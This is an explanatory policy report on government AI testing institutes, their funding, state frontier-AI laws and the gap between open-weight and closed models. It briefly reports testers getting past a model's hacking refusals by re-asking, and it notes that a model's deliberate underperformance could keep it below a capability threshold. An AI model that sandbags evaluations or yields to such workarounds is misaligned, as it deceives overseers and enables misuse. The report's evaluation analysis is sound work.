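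Dividing the work between institutes could save more. If one specialised in hacking, another in biology and a third in languages, each could keep a full team of experts in its field. Developers would have to give several governments access or let institutes share confidential findings. There would also be gaps whenever one government changed its mind. If Britain had left all hacking tests to CAISI, it would have relied on a body that was short of money and leaders, and might not have been allowed to see the results.

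Some duplication is useful because when two institutes test the same model and get different scores, the difference can expose a fault in one of the tests. A strict division of work would remove that check, so it makes more sense for expensive preparation, such as building networks or timing experts, than for the final measurements.

### Using AI to test AI

AI agents could do some of the work that now limits testing. AI models already mark answers and search for cheating. Agents could also draft tasks, repair faulty software, attack safeguards and read thousands of pages of records. The HAWK result suggests how much one specialist can do with a capable model, and this help should improve as the models under test improve.

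If models can do longer tasks every few months, they can probably also do more of the work of building tests. The cost argument overlooks this way for testers to keep up. How much work this saves depends on how much checking people have to do. A hundred new tasks are of little use if staff need a week to find out which are impossible or have two correct answers.

Testers would also have to decide which model to trust with the testing. A developer's existing model may share weaknesses with its successor, such as a failure to recognize the same kind of deception, and could therefore miss them. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, though models from different companies can learn the same mistakes from similar training text. People would still have to check a sample of the AI tester's work, including cases in which it found nothing.

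AI agents would help less with timing people on tasks and running laboratory trials. An agent could recruit participants, keep records and analyse the results, but people would still have to do the tasks. AI is likely to help most with hacking tests, where a computer can check whether an attack worked, and least with biological tests, where the evidence comes from slow laboratory work.

### Who should pay

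Governments could make developers pay for testing. Britain's financial regulators already raise most of their money from the firms they supervise. Anthropic now spends roughly $40 billion a year on computing, and a 0.1% levy on that would raise about $40 million, four times CAISI's allocation.

A fee for each test would work badly while testing is voluntary, because developers could avoid it by not submitting their models. A compulsory levy needs a law. It also needs a formula that developers can't negotiate each year, or an institute might soften its findings before the negotiations. Paying the levy into a general fund would further reduce developers' influence, since no company could then identify its own contribution and ask what it was getting in return.

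By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to increase funding and support for CAISI, ABC News reports. The company may value a credible outside check on its models, or it may prefer one well-staffed federal tester to varying state rules. Neither motive makes the request a bad one, especially if Congress provides the money and OpenAI has no say in how CAISI uses it.

Developers can also offer free use of their models. Under the British plan announced in October, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI and will study biological threats. The government is contributing £100 million, so credits could make up two-thirds of the combined total. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but the lab would still have to replace a great deal of computing if either company withdrew.

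An institute that accepted credits on that scale for testing would have a similar problem. A company unhappy with the institute's findings could let the credits lapse without openly refusing access, and staff would know this when they wrote their next report. A fixed grant agreed several years ahead, with no conditions on publication, would reduce the pressure. Credits from several developers that the institute could use to test any of those developers' models would also reduce it, though a company is unlikely to pay for tests of its rivals.

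AISI has little need to risk accepting free use of models for ordinary tests, because tokens are a small part of its costs. CAISI has more reason to accept it, since a year of thorough testing could take nearly half its budget. The extra $17 million requested for 2027 would cover the 20 hypothetical evaluations almost four times over, without making CAISI depend on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests.

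## Whether testing constrains large developers more than small ones

Critics disagree about which developers testing burdens most. Testing can constrain a developer by taking up staff time and money, delaying a release, prompting changes to the model, or leading a government to block the release. Of these effects, only changes to models are supported by strong public evidence.

Testing probably costs a large company little money. If a thorough evaluation used $210,000 worth of tokens and Anthropic gave them away, it would lose less than it currently spends on computing in three minutes. Staff time could matter more. Anthropic has promised to provide technical staff to work alongside the US government's testers. If five engineers spent a month on such work, a company with 40 engineers would lose an eighth of its engineering time for that month, while one with 4,000 would lose about 0.1%.

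Governments have slowed some releases, but not because of an institute's published findings. In June 2026, one company limited its new models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The White House had earlier opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. There is no sign that the 2024 joint tests changed the launch dates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1.

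There is much better evidence that testing leads developers to make changes than that it blocks a model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their safeguards after AISI and CAISI found weaknesses. The nearest case to a blocked release is the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had already released both models, and Amazon's researchers, not an institute, had made the finding that worried officials.

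The companies named in these cases are all large and American. If a start-up dropped a model because it feared a test, there would be no public record of it. This has probably been rare, though, because no institute outside the EU can make a start-up submit a model.

### Who the rules cover

| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Can a government run the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with AISI or CAISI | The developer's consent | Yes, on agreed terms |
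| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Only if the developer volunteers |
| EU AI Act's strictest rules | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes, the Commission can demand it |
| Basic duties in California, New York and Illinois | Training above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Full duties in the same states | Training above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | No |

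The three state laws, *California SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, share most of their wording. They target catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short report with each new model, including the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

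The Illinois law defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a developer also has to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its assessments when it releases a model. It must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models. In *Big tech, meet big oversight*, McDonald Hopkins expects the law to affect companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

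| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration and fee for large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

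California and New York can fine only large frontier developers for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules, so smaller ones have duties but face no fine for breaching them. The definition of an incident is also narrow, since the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

None of these laws gives officials the right to test a model. A large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can apparently report that none did. The laws do remove one obstacle to voluntary testing. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can let CAISI test a model before publishing the required report.

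Illinois comes closest to compulsory outside scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state to require independent safety audits. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but their job is to check whether the company has obeyed the law, which includes following its own framework. An auditor might discover that the company had skipped a promised test, but would have no duty to run it. The developer can make auditors work on its premises and forbid them from taking notes, and the report it sends to the state is redacted.

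Lawmakers narrowed two of these laws from their original versions. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they responded to opponents of SB 53 by removing a requirement for audits from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York's original definition of a large developer depended on spending more than $100 million on computing for training. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

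### Two opposite complaints

Some critics think that rules and tests entrench the largest companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win favourable regulation, and blamed it for state rules that were hurting start-ups. His complaint was about regulation in general, but the same reasoning can apply to testing.

The argument that testing burdens small developers more is partly that fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, it would take 5% of the revenue of a company earning $100 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. The other part is that companies that work with an institute early get to know the officials who write the next rules, and those officials may come to treat the companies' habits as normal.

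A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, could give developers that cooperate early a legal advantage. As introduced, it would treat a developer as complying if it had a suitable agreement with a federal agency, which a company already working with CAISI might obtain more easily than a newcomer. The law that Illinois passed is stricter, because only a federal law, regulation or guidance document that includes independent audits can substitute for its requirements.

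The present rules mostly exempt small companies, and institutes pay for most of their own testing, which is the best reply to the argument that testing entrenches large developers. Good relations with government also gave Anthropic limited protection, since the export controls were applied to it after weeks of joint testing. The entrenchment argument is more convincing for companies just above the $500 million threshold, which need the same annual audit in Illinois as Google does. These laws may therefore favour the largest companies over medium-sized rivals more than over start-ups.

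The opposite complaint is that exempting small and foreign companies leaves a dangerous gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that open-weight models are only months behind the leaders in ability but far behind in safety. It cites a finding by SaferAI, a non-profit, that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, highlighted AISI's finding that open-weight models were catching up in hacking ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the companies that publish these models.

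California's legislature accepted part of this argument when it passed SB 53. In the law's findings, it described a need to avoid burdening smaller companies but acknowledged that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may need another law.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that a company behind the frontier rarely creates a new danger. Institutes will usually have tested a stronger closed model first, and they can test an open-weight model without its developer's help. The risk also depends on how widely a model is used, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* urges policymakers to study where people deploy Chinese open-weight models. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point. Low use only partly reduces the risk, however, because a criminal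 needs just one copy.

The two complaints conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about paperwork and access to officials, while the second is about what a model can do. A government could exempt small companies from the frameworks and audits but still test their most capable models. Whether that is worth doing depends largely on how far those models are behind those of large developers.

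### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail the frontier by four to seven months. It found closed models with similar results and counted the months between release dates. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

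That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking at the time. So V4 Pro trailed the best models by more than seven months on long attacks. AISI regards its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has few networks.

CAISI tests Chinese models after release by downloading their weights and running them on servers it rents. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 did much better in hacking than overall, matching an American model two months newer.

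| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
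| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

CAISI combines results with a method that examiners use to compare students who have taken different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best explain which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

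V4 Pro had a combined score of 800 and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro would solve half the time. But the gap varied widely by field. On three sets of school competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. On difficult hacking exercises, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

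Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three sets of tasks produced most of the gap. CAISI ran only part of the hacking set on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, scored the abstract reasoning puzzles differently from the public leaderboard, and kept one of its software tests private. CAISI weights all fields equally, and all sets of tasks equally within each field, so these three account for about half of V4 Pro's combined score.

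CAISI's use of a private test is defensible because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen, and because CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. DeepSeek chose its own set of tests, which made V4 Pro look only two months behind. The estimated hacking score is harder to defend, especially in an assessment that matters mainly for national security.

The choice of harness is another problem. In October 2025, *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) said that a weak harness had led CAISI to understate DeepSeek V3.1's performance on a standard software test. Brand and Lambert later argued more broadly that testers should run each model in the harness it was trained to use. CAISI gives every model the same simple set-up for a fair comparison. It checked its DeepSeek V4 Pro set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's result on a set of science questions. This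 check would detect a faulty installation but not a harness that handled long programming tasks badly.

The direction of the trend is also in dispute. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking. Brand and Lambert read CAISI's May chart as showing a widening gap overall, while on Epoch AI's index it stayed at roughly three to seven months. The two critics also disagree about the size of the error, since Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap as a single number, and the range of two to eight months for V4 Pro supports him.

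AISI and CAISI agree more closely on GLM-5.2, which both found comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Their agreement is better evidence than either result alone, though the results aren't fully independent because the two institutes share software and methods.

### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

In July 2026, the institutes had an unusual chance to test a Chinese model early. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

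Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never made the target run the attacker's code, the most serious result, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

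Kimi K3 had therefore reproduced only part of the spring's jump in hacking ability. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the Chrome flaws alone. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Their published assessment did not advise Moonshot to withhold the weights, and the company later released them, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

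### A company with $400 million in revenue

Suppose an American company that earned $400 million last year is about to publish the weights of a model that matches a closed model AISI and CAISI tested six months ago. The rules that apply to the company depend partly on how much computing power it used to train the model.

| Rule | Trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations |
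|---|---|---|
| States' basic duties | No | Yes |
| States' frameworks, risk summaries and audits | No | No, because revenue is too low |
| EU's strictest rules, if it offers the model there | Presumably yes | Presumably yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Only if the model passes the hacking threshold and the company volunteers | Same |
| Testing agreement with CAISI | Only if the company signs one | Same |

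The executive order's threshold is secret, so its effect is hard to predict. If officials keep it fixed, a model that matches an earlier covered model will be covered too. If they raise it as the frontier advances, the same model could fall below the threshold even though it is just as useful to a hacker as the earlier one.

The company's model could also be more dangerous than the closed model it matches, because filters and bans don't work on downloaded copies. Refusals may not help much either. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's short hacking tasks, but testers got around this by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused to develop a working attack in ten practical tasks. Only the questions stated a harmful purpose, which may explain part of the difference from SaferAI's result.

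If an institute tested the model before the company published the weights, the company could keep them private, or offer the model through an API for a few months while defenders fixed the flaws the model could find. Cost is no reason to skip the test, since ten full attempts at The Last Ones would come to about $460 for GLM-5.2 and $12 for V4 Pro at advertised prices, compared with $850 for Opus 4.6.

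By testing a smaller developer's model after publication, an institute could still warn banks, hospitals and software companies, and tell officials whether the lag behind large developers was shrinking. Much of that warning should already have come six months earlier, if the institute shared its findings from testing the closed model. Testing large developers can therefore help protect people against smaller developers' later models, even when no rule covers the smaller companies.

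Z.ai is a real company with some of these features. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. If that growth continued, Z.ai would earn about $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. It would first count as a large frontier developer in 2029, assuming it also trained a model above the computing threshold. By July 2026, investors already valued it at $65 billion.

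### Whom each threshold misses

Revenue is easy to check for a listed company and gives some idea of who can afford an audit, but it has little to do with how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers would fall below the threshold, as Z.ai would for now. The states count the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by moving its AI work to a subsidiary.

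Computing is closer to what makes a model capable, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. It misses companies that train efficiently. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, but each token passes through only about 49 billion of them, and the usual estimate counts only those. 4o4 AI's *DeepSeek's new models are so efficient they'll run on a toaster* gives its training text as 33 trillion tokens, which implies:

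6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The estimate for V4 Pro's first stage of training is too rough to show which side of the EU's threshold the model is on, and it is only about a tenth of the states' threshold of 10²⁶. The states also count later training, but DeepSeek would have had to use more than nine times as much computing in later training as in the first stage to reach their threshold. V4 Pro is therefore probably not a frontier model under any of the three laws, whatever DeepSeek earns.

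Computing thresholds also miss people who modify a powerful model using little computing. California's definition appears to require that the developer itself used the necessary computing, so someone who removed the refusals from another company's open-weight model would not qualify. New York's original law partly addressed this by also covering some smaller models with similar capabilities if their computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended text has no such provision.

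A capability threshold would cover an efficient model and exempt a large but mediocre one, which is what a government worried about misuse should want. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it, and poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance could leave a dangerous model below the threshold. The American version also measures only hacking. A small company may not know until training ends that it will face extra duties.

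California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions every year from 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that they are covered. Both criteria favour definitions based on computing or revenue over those based on capability. The department can only recommend changes to the thresholds, and the legislature would have to make them.

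Governments could reduce these gaps with a cheap first test. Any company planning to publish the weights of a general-purpose model could run a short public set of hacking and biology tasks. A model that scored above a set level would go to an institute for two weeks of testing at public expense. A start-up would lose some time but would not need an auditor or compliance department. The rule would be hard to enforce against Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot, so the institutes would still depend on testing their models quickly, as they did with Kimi K3.
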